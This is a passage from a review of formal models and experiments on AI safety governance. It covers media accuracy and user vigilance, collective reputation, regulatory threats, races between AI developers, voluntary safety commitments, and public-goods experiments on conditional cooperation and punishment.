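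In practice only some users will follow good media, and the left side of the condition shrinks in proportion to their share. At 90 percent accuracy, developers do better by choosing safety if more than about 31 percent of users follow the good outlet. Even if the outlet were perfectly accurate, more than a quarter of users would have to follow it. A large enough minority of attentive users can therefore protect everyone else.

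Nobody has measured *q* for real coverage of AI safety. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention some cases in which coverage changed a company's behaviour. Google changed its AI search answers in 2024 after one of them recommended glue as a pizza ingredient, and OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after the news site Vox exposed them. In both cases journalists had a screenshot or a document to publish. They would probably be much less accurate about whether a developer had tested a model for long enough.

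### Why users stop paying attention

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues use replicator equations to model how common each strategy becomes in its population. A strategy spreads when it earns more than its population's average and declines when it earns less. The change is fastest when the difference in earnings is large and the strategy is neither very rare nor nearly universal.

With the payoffs in the table, a user's best strategy depends on the share of products that are safe. Below about 30 percent, she should refuse everything. Between about 30 and 88 percent, she should follow the good outlet. Above 88 percent, she should adopt everything, because the outlet seldom protects her from an unsafe product and sometimes warns her against a safe one. If all products are safe, she gets 4 by adopting everything and only 3.1 by following the good outlet.

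Once most products are safe, users do better by relying on other people's vigilance than by being vigilant themselves, which is second-order free-riding. A careless developer then earns 4 from a trusting user, compared with 0.4 from a vigilant one, so the trust created by careful developers' restraint makes free-riding on safety profitable.

In the simulations, user and developer behavior cycles. As more users follow the good outlet, developers become safer. Users who adopt every system then take over, unsafe developers exploit them, and the good outlet becomes worth paying for again. A population in which all developers are safe and all users trust them is stable only if the cost of safety is negative.

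The populations can also collapse into a state in which all developers are unsafe and all users refuse their products. In two simulations with a safety cost of 2, the cycle continued when half of the developers were safe at the start, but the populations collapsed when 45 percent were. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points in their main scenario, and 38.6 percent led to collapse. The average cooperation rate was 0.54, but this combines the share of safe developers with the share of users who adopt, so the rate would be 0.5 even if all developers were unsafe and all users adopted their products.

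Cooperation recovered from collapse in simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, who occasionally tried a strategy at random. All developers started out unsafe and all users started out refusing everything, yet the populations reached high levels of cooperation. However, the cost of safety was only 1 in these runs.

The payoffs also imply, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that users are indifferent between following the good outlet and adopting everything when about 88 percent of developers are safe. This balance point depends only on the users' payoffs, so making safety cheaper for developers would not raise it, but would reduce the number of vigilant users needed to maintain it. Making good coverage free would raise it to about 95 percent. These percentages are only a rough guide because the populations circle the balance point without settling there, but they suggest that subsidising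 information could raise the share of safe developers more than subsidising safety would, at least while safety still costs something.

### Users who check occasionally

Most users deal with the same developer many times, so *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models each user and developer interacting for ten rounds. It defines trust as checking less often. For example, one type of user checks every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then checks a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds, this user checks less than half as often as one who always checks.

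Repetition makes a user's threat to leave much stronger. In the main example, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.39 from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If all users start by adopting, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one when more than about 11 percent of users check. The threshold in the media example is 31 percent.

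This still doesn't guarantee safety, because checking has a cost. In the replicator simulation, developers quickly became safe when that cost was low. At a cost of 0.5 per round, they cycled between safe and unsafe conduct. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, then developers became unsafe, and finally users stopped adopting.

The results were better when simulated users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. At a checking cost of 2, learners who picked a random strategy 1 percent of the time still ended in collapse. When they picked one 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers stayed safe, because experimentation kept some vigilant users in the population.

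The model makes occasional checking look better than it is because it assumes that developers are either safe in all ten rounds or unsafe in all ten. It leaves out strategic free-riders, who would behave safely until users checked less often and then start cutting corners on safety.

### Who pays for the investigation

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues take it for granted that a good outlet exists. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treat commentators as self-interested too. A commentator earns a reward for a correct recommendation and loses reputation for a wrong one. If all users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when

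chance of error without investigating × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

Suppose a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, and the penalty for being wrong is 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any positive reward is enough to make investigating worthwhile. If it costs 5, the reward must exceed 9. If only half the users pay attention, the sum of the reward and the penalty must double. Commentators therefore have less incentive to investigate when users lose interest.

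Balabanova and colleagues add a population of regulators and compare two versions of the model. In one, commentators investigate developers, and users avoid any developer exposed as unsafe. Developers therefore profit from being safe whenever safety costs them less than they gain from adoption. They can then be safe without effective regulation, and regulators stop making an effort because there are no unsafe developers to catch.

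In the other version, commentators investigate regulators, and users adopt AI only if they hear that regulation is effective. Full cooperation is stable only if investigating is worthwhile for commentators, the regulator gains more from the adoption of AI than regulation costs it, and the fine for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. Cooperation can therefore fail in more ways than when commentators investigate developers directly. But journalists may find it easier to judge one regulator than the internal practices of several companies, and the model omits this possible advantage because it gives both kinds of investigation the same cost.

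Safe development is more stable in this paper than in Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, largely because users have fewer options. They can follow the commentators or refuse AI, but they cannot adopt everything without checking, the strategy that erodes vigilance in the other model. But if unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI, a state with no investigation, adoption, safety or regulation is also stable.

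Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game. In each run, four copies of either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large took the roles of commentator, user, developer and regulator. Each received a list of the 16 possible outcomes with their payoffs and made one choice, without communicating with the others.

When commentators investigated developers, the agents behaved largely as the theory predicted. Commentators investigated when the reward was high enough, developers mostly chose safety, and regulators didn't regulate. When commentators investigated regulators, regulators still mostly failed to regulate, although the theory predicted they often would. Developers also took more advantage of others than the theory predicted. As a commentator, GPT-4o investigated more often than Mistral Large.

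The one-round format may explain the difference. Regulators benefit from regulating only if commentators investigate and users listen, and the agents had no earlier rounds to learn whether this would happen. In the evolutionary model, populations have a long time to adjust to each other. The experiment shows how two language models, both now superseded, respond to a list of payoffs, and it is weak evidence about how real regulators or companies would behave.

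### When the public cannot tell developers apart

The accuracy of coverage also determines whether backlash is an individual or a collective sanction. Suppose again that adoption is worth 4 and that all users follow the same kind of outlet. At 70 percent accuracy, an unsafe developer loses 2.8 on average and a safe one loses 1.2. At 50 percent, each loses 2 on average, so spending on safety does not reduce a developer's expected loss from backlash.

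Economists have studied the extreme case in which buyers know only the group's average quality. In Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, *N* identical firms share one reputation, which gradually moves towards the average quality of their products. Buyers pay more when the reputation is better. Each firm bears the full cost of its own quality but shares the resulting improvement in reputation with all the others. In the long run, each chooses its quality so that

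gain in price from slightly better reputation = (1 + *rN*/*γ*) × cost of slightly better quality,

where *r* is the discount rate and *γ* is the speed at which buyers learn. The larger the multiplier in brackets, the sooner firms stop improving quality. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a learning speed of 0.5 a year, the multiplier is 1.1 for a single firm and 1.6 for six. If buyers learn five times more slowly, it rises to 4 for six firms.

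The formula makes the generous assumption that each firm expects the others' quality to move in step with the shared reputation. In Winfree and McCluskey's case of a single cheater that expects the others to keep their quality constant, the multiplier for six firms is 6.6 even at the faster learning speed.

Apples from Washington State are a real example of a shared reputation. They carry a sticker that shows where they come from but not how they taste. Large packing houses add their own stickers, while smaller growers can sell poor apples under the shared name. An earlier study by McCluskey and others found that the apples' reputation was still good in the late 1990s but declining. The industry obtained a law against selling the previous year's crop as fresh after 1 October, but a packing company sued and a court sided with the company in 2002.

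Winfree and McCluskey recommend minimum quality standards. Firms could instead threaten to lower their own quality for a while if anyone cheats, but this threat has the same drawback as the threat to abandon restraint in the six-developer example.

Buyers usually know something about individual firms as well. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, a working paper published as a journal article in 1996), people see part of each member's record and judge the rest by how the group has behaved. Good and bad reputations can therefore both sustain themselves. Suppose that cheating gains a member 1 per period, that being trusted is worth 4 more than being distrusted, that half of its partners find out about past cheating, and that the next period counts 90 percent as much as this one. In a trusted group, a member who cheats loses 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 per period from lost trust, which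 is more than it gains, so it does better by being honest. In a distrusted group, partners are suspicious even of members with a clean record, so an honest member gives up 1 and gets nothing for it.

A single bad episode can permanently move a group from the good state to the bad one. If all members cheat once, those with stained records keep cheating because they have less to lose. Outsiders can't tell innocent new members from cheaters who were never caught. With the numbers above, newcomers will cheat from the start if they expect suspicion to last 11 periods or more, and suspicion then never fades. A one-period crackdown may therefore have no lasting effect. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, allows conditions to vary at random and also finds that reputations persist. A group can keep a good reputation after conditions worsen, and a group with a bad reputation may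 not benefit when conditions improve.

This applies only partly to frontier AI. The public knows the leading companies by name and can blame one of them for a visible accident. But outsiders see little of how thoroughly each company tests its models, so they are likely to judge each company's testing by what they know about the industry. A careful developer can then suffer for a rival's conduct.

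### What the models leave out

Users in these models lose only a product's benefits when they refuse it. But a company that has built its software around one AI model may be unable to leave quickly, so it counts as a user who adopts everything. In the media example with a safety cost of 1, safety can still be worthwhile for developers if up to 69 percent of users are locked in. With a safety cost of 2, the limit falls to about 37 percent. The models also don't let dissatisfied users reward a safer competitor by switching to it, which would encourage safety.

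The replicator equations also assume very large populations in which no single developer affects the outcome. A frontier AI company, however, could anticipate that its own misconduct would make the public more vigilant, which might deter it. It could also try to influence media coverage.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume that media errors are equally likely in both directions and that each user follows one outlet. They acknowledge that real outlets can be biased for or against AI, and that people hear conflicting reports. Their condition can be adapted to biased outlets by using the difference between how often an outlet recommends safe developers and how often it recommends unsafe ones. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, this difference must exceed 25 percentage points. If everyone followed a hostile outlet that recommended 40 percent of safe developers and 5 percent of unsafe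 ones, developers would still do better by being safe. They would not if the outlet condemned or praised every AI company, so partisan coverage does the most harm when its verdict doesn't depend on what the developer did.

The most important omission for frontier AI is harm to people who don't use the product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues state that their model covers only risks to the user. An AI system that helps someone carry out a cyberattack may still serve its ordinary customers well. Self-interested users who benefit from an unsafe product gain nothing by paying to find out that it is unsafe, and they won't punish the developer. Bashir and colleagues show that universal adoption of unsafe AI is then a stable outcome unless the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. In their model, an institution, rather than users, imposes that penalty.

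## Formal models of regulation and the threat of it

A government is the obvious institution to penalise unsafe development. It can influence companies before it passes any law, because an industry that expects strict rules may change its behaviour to avoid them. Norwegian firms, for example, signed voluntary waste agreements after the government threatened to tax packaging. Economists have modelled such threats since the 1990s, mostly in studies of pollution.

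### Voluntary action under the threat of a mandate

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that negotiates with one firm, or with an industry's representative, over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a mandate. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists (Segerson and Miceli, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, 1997), and the cuts are generally larger when a mandate is more likely.

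To see why both sides can gain, suppose that a full safety programme would cost a developer 10 but half of it only 2.5, because each further precaution costs more than the last. If a mandate for the full programme is 50 percent likely, the developer expects to pay 5. It would rather carry out half the programme for certain, which gives the regulator as much safety as it could expect from waiting. The developer would accept up to about 71 percent of the programme, the share that would cost it about 5. The share they agree on, between 50 and 71 percent, depends on who bargains better.

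When several firms face the same threat of regulation, each would prefer that the others act to avert it. Segerson and Miceli concluded that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson show in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (a 2003 working paper, published as a journal article in 2008) that an agreement can survive some free-riding.

Suppose a mandate would cost each of six firms 10, and they can avert it by spending 36 in total. If four firms split the bill equally, each pays 9 to avoid a cost of 10, while the other two pay nothing. None of the four will leave, because the remaining three would have to pay 12 each and would rather accept the mandate. Neither free-rider will join, because it would then pay 7.2 instead of nothing.

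The number of firms that must pay depends on how likely the mandate is:

| Chance of the mandate | Expected cost to each firm | Firms that pay | Payment by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 80% | 8 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 65% | 6.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | none | none |

As the mandate becomes less likely, more firms have to share the cost of the voluntary effort. At a 60 percent chance, the effort is barely worthwhile even if all six firms share the cost, and below that it fails. A safety pledge that every company has signed may therefore be a sign that the threat of a mandate is weak and the pledge is close to collapse. Doing nothing is also stable, even when the mandate is certain, because no firm would spend 36 alone to save 10.

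Dawson and Segerson model identical firms that are certain to face an emissions tax if they jointly miss a target. They prove that there is always a coalition that meets the target, and that it is the smallest one whose members do no worse than under the tax. Every firm would prefer to be outside the coalition, and the model can't predict which firms will be in it.

Free-riding here raises the cost of meeting the target, but the industry still meets it. In one example, two firms must cut four units of pollution between them. A tax would lead each firm to cut two units at a cost of $4, or $8 in total. Under the threat of the tax, one firm makes the whole cut for $16, because the last units are the most expensive. That firm still saves money, since under the tax it would have paid $32 in addition to the $4 for its cuts.

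This works for pollution because one factory can cut emissions on behalf of another, but a careful AI lab cannot test a rival's unreleased model. Volunteers could pay for shared safety research or common tests, but if the government wants every frontier model to meet a standard, all six developers have to comply. This is the weakest-link problem again. Each developer would pay 6 to avoid a mandate costing 10, but a single developer that doubts the government will act could trigger the mandate for all six.

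### Penalties that fall on the whole industry

The mandate is a collective sanction that keeps the four firms cooperating because the full loss arrives as soon as one of them stops paying. Public anger at an industry may instead grow gradually with each free-rider, in which case it affects cooperation differently.

In the earlier example with six developers, restraint costs a developer 10 and brings every developer 4, and three cooperate when there is no sanction. If each free-rider also costs every developer 3, for instance because customers lose trust in AI products generally, each developer loses 18 when nobody practises restraint. Two developers that act together each gain 8 from their restraint, pay 10 for it and lose 12 because of the four free-riders. Their payoff of −14 is better than −18, so two developers are now enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A third member would get −7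 by staying and −4 by leaving, so the stable coalition shrinks from three to two.

The table compares this with individual sanctions that apply whether or not a coalition exists.

| Loss caused by each free-rider | Cooperators | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a free-rider | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 3 for the free-rider alone | 2 | −2 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 for every developer | 2 | −14 | −4 | −44 |
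| 18 for the free-rider alone | 6 | 14 | none left | 84 |

A developer that switches to restraint avoids a loss of 3 whether the sanction is individual or collective, so the coalition has two members in both cases. But the collective sanction also takes 12 from each cooperator for conduct the cooperator can't control. Each free-rider causes a total loss of 18. If that whole loss fell on the free-rider alone, all six developers would practise restraint.

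A collective sanction can achieve this too if each free-rider costs every developer more than 6. Restraint then brings a developer 4 directly and saves it more than 6, which together exceed the cost of 10. But the public would have to be willing to inflict more than 36 in damage for each free-rider, six times as much as with an individual sanction, which seems a lot to ask of customers.

### When regulation helps in a race

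In these models safety only costs money. In a race it also costs time, and time may decide who wins. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two developers that compete over many rounds to be first with a powerful AI system. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one and avoids a safety cost *c* in each round. The developers share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speed, which gives these payoffs:

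| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Unsafe developer | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

The first developer to finish also wins a large prize, and developers of equal speed split it. But a developer that always acts unsafely suffers a disaster with probability *p* and then loses everything it has earned. In the original version, a developer may also be caught acting unsafely in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

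In a typical case, a safe developer needs 100 rounds, an unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast, the prize is 10,000, the market is worth 4 per round and safety costs 1. If the risk of disaster is 60 percent and nobody detects unsafe conduct, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 61 | 31 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, with unsafe development as the defection.

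When the prize is large, two thresholds determine whether regulation helps. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent in this case. Developers in the model copy successful rivals, and safety tends to spread only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues therefore distinguish three situations:

- Above 78 percent, developers become safe by themselves, so regulation changes little.
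- Between 33 and 78 percent, they become unsafe although they would jointly earn more by being safe. Regulation helps here.
- Below 33 percent, they become unsafe and jointly earn more that way. A rule that forces them to be safe suppresses what Han and colleagues consider useful innovation.

More competitors make regulation more necessary, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins. The threat of retaliation, which can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, does not help in this race, because a safe developer that turns unsafe after seeing its rival cheat is already one round behind, and the first to finish takes the whole prize.

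If the prize is so distant that the ordinary market matters more, detection has more influence than speed. With a 50 percent chance of detection per round, the payoffs imply that safety spreads however small the risk of disaster. But when that risk is below a third, developers would jointly earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes monitor less and encourage risk-taking.

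That advice depends on their measure of social welfare, the average payoff to developers. They also examine disasters that hurt competing developers, but users and bystanders have no payoffs in the model. If each disaster cost outsiders nine times what it cost the developer, the 33 percent threshold would fall to about 3 percent. The survey estimates that Gan mentions, 5 to 10 percent, lie between these thresholds, so whether the same rule would suppress useful innovation or prevent needless harm depends on whether losses to outsiders are counted.

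### Sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model safe developers that can respond to their competitors' conduct. A punisher slows an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the media or by refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a safe competitor by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed by doing this.

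Punishment can work even if it slows both developers equally. If each loses three-quarters of the unsafe developer's original speed, the punisher's own project halts, but the risk above which punishers tend to displace unsafe developers falls from 78 to about 56 percent. If each loses the unsafe developer's full speed, neither ever finishes, and the threshold falls to 33 percent.

Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, the threshold falls to about 44 percent. But rewarders remain rare, because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards without giving any. Punishers face a similar problem of second-order free-riding. Once everyone is safe, a developer that never punishes does just as well as one that would, so punishers can gradually disappear and unsafe developers can return.

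In the simulations, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards did in most cases where safety was collectively better. The exceptions were rewards that took a lot from the giver but gave the recipient much more. Where the risk was low, however, effective punishment that took little from the punisher also stopped unsafe development that would have been worth the risk, and rewards didn't. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. This makes sense if the main danger is lost innovation. If a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, not knowing the risk is a reason to prefer sanctions, since rewards may leave too many developers neglecting safety.

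Another way to avoid punishing harmless risk-taking is to penalise only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree, before they compete, to act safely. Signatories can punish a partner that breaks the agreement, but nobody punishes a developer that refuses to sign. Typical signatories in the model act safely only when their partner has also signed.

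In the payoffs above, at a 60 percent risk, two developers that sign and keep their word earn 51 each, before any cost of signing. A developer that refuses to sign faces an unsafe rival and earns 31. One that signs and then cheats would earn 61, so the punishment must exceed 10 to deter cheating. At a 20 percent risk, two unsafe developers earn about 62 each, so they have no reason to sign, and nobody penalises them for not signing.

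In the simulations, developers that openly refused to commit dominated at low risk, and signatories that punished cheats dominated in part of the middle range. At higher risk, most developers acted safely without signing. When punishing hurt the punisher a lot relative to its effect on the cheat, some developers signed and cheated. Results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats, which also spares signatories that loss.

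However, each agreement in the model has only two parties, so a developer can easily be safe towards a rival that signs and unsafe towards one that refuses. A real company can't make this distinction when it skips tests on its main AI system, because it skips them for everyone. If five of six companies sign, they must either abandon their safety measures altogether or let the sixth benefit from them. They could still exclude the sixth from other deals, as in Kapelko's scheme.

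### When a weak safety standard makes products less safe

Regulators must also decide which companies a rule covers. One company often builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard for the second company alone can make the final product less safe.

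The general developer moves first and chooses how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of its own contribution.

In the simplest example, the companies share revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the government requires the specialist's final product to reach 0.4, a standard it already exceeds. The general developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to supply the whole 0.4. Its share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so it is slightly better off. The specialist is worse off, and the product is 20 percent less safe.

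Without the standard, this would not work, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 if the general developer contributed nothing, and revenue would fall too far. The standard requires the specialist to fill the gap, and the general developer takes advantage of that. Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in every version of their model with such costs, some weak standard backfires if both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies negotiate how to share the revenue doesn't prevent this.

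Setting safety standards for both companies can benefit them both. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. They could not achieve this with an informal promise, because each would save money by contributing less than it had agreed.

The model leaves out competition among general developers, which might stop them from cutting safety if specialists could easily switch to a safer AI model. It also assumes that customers recognise safety and pay for it. If they didn't, neither company would invest in safety, so a weak standard could not reduce that investment. The backfiring effect is therefore most plausible for faults customers can see, such as wrong answers in a medical product, and least plausible for a hidden ability to help with cyberattacks.

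### Doing just enough to avoid a law

An industry can also prevent a strict law by giving the public less reason to demand one. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), consumers must spend resources to act politically, and firms deter them from organising by improving their own conduct first.

Suppose a strict AI safety law would be worth 20 to the public, but a campaign to pass it would cost 8. If developers voluntarily provide safety worth slightly more than 12, the law would add less than 8, and nobody will campaign for it. The public gets less safety than under the law but avoids the cost of the campaign, so it is slightly better off overall. Developers gain too if the voluntary measures cost them less than the law would. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* establishes conditions under which self-regulation benefits some and harms nobody, once the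 costs of influencing policy are included.

The amount of safety developers provide voluntarily depends on how easily the public can organise. If the campaign cost 3, developers would have to provide safety worth 17. If it cost 20 or more, they would not have to provide any. Backlash can therefore improve companies' conduct without leading to a law, as long as they believe it could.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases more when the threat grew. This evidence is indirect, because members of these groups may also put pressure on companies as customers and neighbours.

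A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it after the campaign for a law has faded. An AI developer can much more easily withdraw a testing policy or a promise to delay a model, so the public may have to keep up the threat of regulation. Firms can also still free-ride. Dawson and Segerson note that in this model every firm does too little, whereas in their own some firms make all the effort and the rest make none.

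The threat of regulation depends on politics, which the industry can influence. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, environmental and industry lobbies compete to influence the legislature, and their efforts determine how likely it is to impose a pollution limit. An agreement that improves welfare still emerges, and it is more efficient than the limit. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is less optimistic about programmes in which a government offers publicity and modest help to firms that meet environmental goals. Governments may use these programmes as weak substitutes when political opposition has made a tax impossible. A voluntary AI safety agreement could likewise mean that companies fear a law, or that the government has given up on passing one, in which case companies that break the agreement have little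 to fear from the government.

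## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The models in the last three sections assume that developers, users and officials do what benefits them most, or gradually copy others who do. Experimenters can check this by paying people to play similar games. They mostly use the public-goods game, in which each member of a small group decides how much money to give to a project that benefits the whole group.

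### Most people cooperate only if others do

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or give to a project, and each token given paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Giving a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6. Each student would end up with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. If three gave everything and one gave nothing, the free-rider would get 44 tokens and the others 24 each.

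The students filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. A random draw decided which member's table would count in each group. The other three each gave an amount they had chosen without knowing what anyone else would do. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent entered zero everywhere in the table, and 14 percent gave more up to a point and then less. Even the conditional cooperators were a little selfish. Only four of the 22 always matched the others exactly, and only 12 percent of the entries by all 22 were above the others' average.

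Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions fall in almost all experiments where groups play repeatedly. One free-rider can start the decline even if everyone else is perfectly fair. Suppose three members always give what the other three gave on average in the previous round, while the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3. Fischbacher and Gächter ran a later experiment, reported in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), and again attributed the decline to people who want to give somewhat less than others do. They classified 55 percent of participants as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free-riders.

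These experiments test the last of the five links, whether cooperators keep cooperating. OpenAI's rule for relaxing its safety requirements in response to a less careful competitor resembles an entry in one of these tables. If developers behave like the students, a single developer that refuses to cooperate could gradually lead the rest to abandon their restraint, even though most of them would be happy to cooperate with each other.

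Partial cooperation may be even more fragile than average contributions suggest. Cheung (2013) also asked people how they would respond to different combinations of contributions from others, and found that they became more selfish when those contributions were more unequal. A developer may therefore show less restraint when two of its three rivals are careful and one is careless than when all three are moderately careful.

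### Punishing individual free-riders

In the basic game, people can respond to a free-rider only by giving less themselves, which in effect punishes the other cooperators too. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2000, let players punish individuals. Their 112 students played the same game, with the same payoffs, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, everyone saw what each member had given and could assign up to ten points to any of them. Each point took away 10 percent of that person's income for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

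Some groups stayed together, while others changed members at random after every round. The table shows how many of their 20 tokens people gave.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Permanent groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Many free-riders evidently started contributing more because they expected punishment, before anyone had punished them.

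Deterring a free-rider was cheap in this game. Someone who gives nothing while the three others give everything gets 44 tokens instead of 32. If each of the others spent 1 token to assign one punishment point, the free-rider would lose 13.2 tokens, more than the 12 gained. People punished much harder than that. In permanent groups, those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which cost them about two-thirds of their income for the round.

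The punishers had no material reason to do this, especially in changing groups, where they would almost certainly not meet the same people in the next round. In a 2002 follow-up, no two people met more than once, and cooperation still flourished when punishment was possible. Fehr and Gächter report that free-riding made cooperators angry, and they argue that this anger makes the threat of punishment credible. Second-order free-riding may be less of an obstacle than in the models of users and media, because angry people may keep punishing when they no longer benefit from it.

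However, the experiment built in the first link, detection, by showing everyone exactly what each member had given. Outsiders don't see a developer's testing that clearly, even when they are angry.

People also punished each other more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average. By this standard, a developer that skips a test might provoke a strong reaction if every other developer runs it, but none if nobody does. Permanent groups largely settled on full contributions, with 82.5 percent of their members contributing everything in the last round. Changing groups never agreed on a standard, and their members' last contributions ranged from nothing to everything. Frontier developers are more like a permanent group, but they would first need to agree on which safety measures count as a full contribution.

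### Punishing cooperators

Some of the students in Zurich also punished people who had given more than average, though much less severely. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public-goods experiments in 16 places around the world. In some, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, which cancelled the benefit of punishment for cooperation. Such punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

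Low contributors who punished in this way may have been retaliating in advance, not necessarily acting out of hostility to cooperators. Cheung found that they expected to be punished themselves and didn't specifically target high contributors. Similarly, an AI developer criticized over its safety record might attack its critics' motives, whether or not those critics were careful themselves.

Backlash can therefore weaken the fifth link as well as strengthen it. If investors attack one company for delaying a model and customers attack another for rushing one out, the two reactions could cancel out. A survey that measures only how angry people are at AI companies would not show this, because the effect depends on which conduct angers them.

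### Choosing to be punishable

The experimenters decided whether punishment was possible in these experiments, whereas developers would have to accept it voluntarily or have it imposed on them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let participants choose repeatedly between a group with punishment and a group without it. Most chose the group without punishment at first, but the group with punishment cooperated much more, and nearly everyone eventually joined it.

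This is encouraging for agreements among developers, but in the experiment, people who stayed in the group without punishment got nothing from the other group's contributions. An AI developer that stays out of an agreement still benefits from the lower risk that members' efforts produce, so it has less reason to join. Private benefits for members, such as Kapelko's trades in data and computing power, would make the situation more like the experiment.

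Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied a situation more like a safety agreement. Participants could set up an institution that punished its members for contributing too little but had no power over anyone who stayed out. They often did, and cooperation rose. But they were reluctant to go ahead if anyone stayed out, even when those who joined would have gained.

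The coalition models predict more tolerance of free-riding. In the six-developer example, three cooperate although the free-riders earn six times as much. Real people might find this so unfair that they would rather have no agreement. Their refusal would make partial cooperation less likely, but it could also help achieve full cooperation, because a potential holdout would know that staying out may destroy the agreement.

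### A race between two companies

Public-goods games have no prize for being first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, to play a race based on Han's earlier models, and 340 finished. Each player represented a company competing with one other company for technological supremacy.

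In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100, and companies that tie get 50 each.

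A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk *r* of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A company that loses the race never suffers a setback, and one company's setback does not hurt the other.

If each company either always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe, the average payoffs are:

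| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *r*) | 68 × (1 − *r*) |

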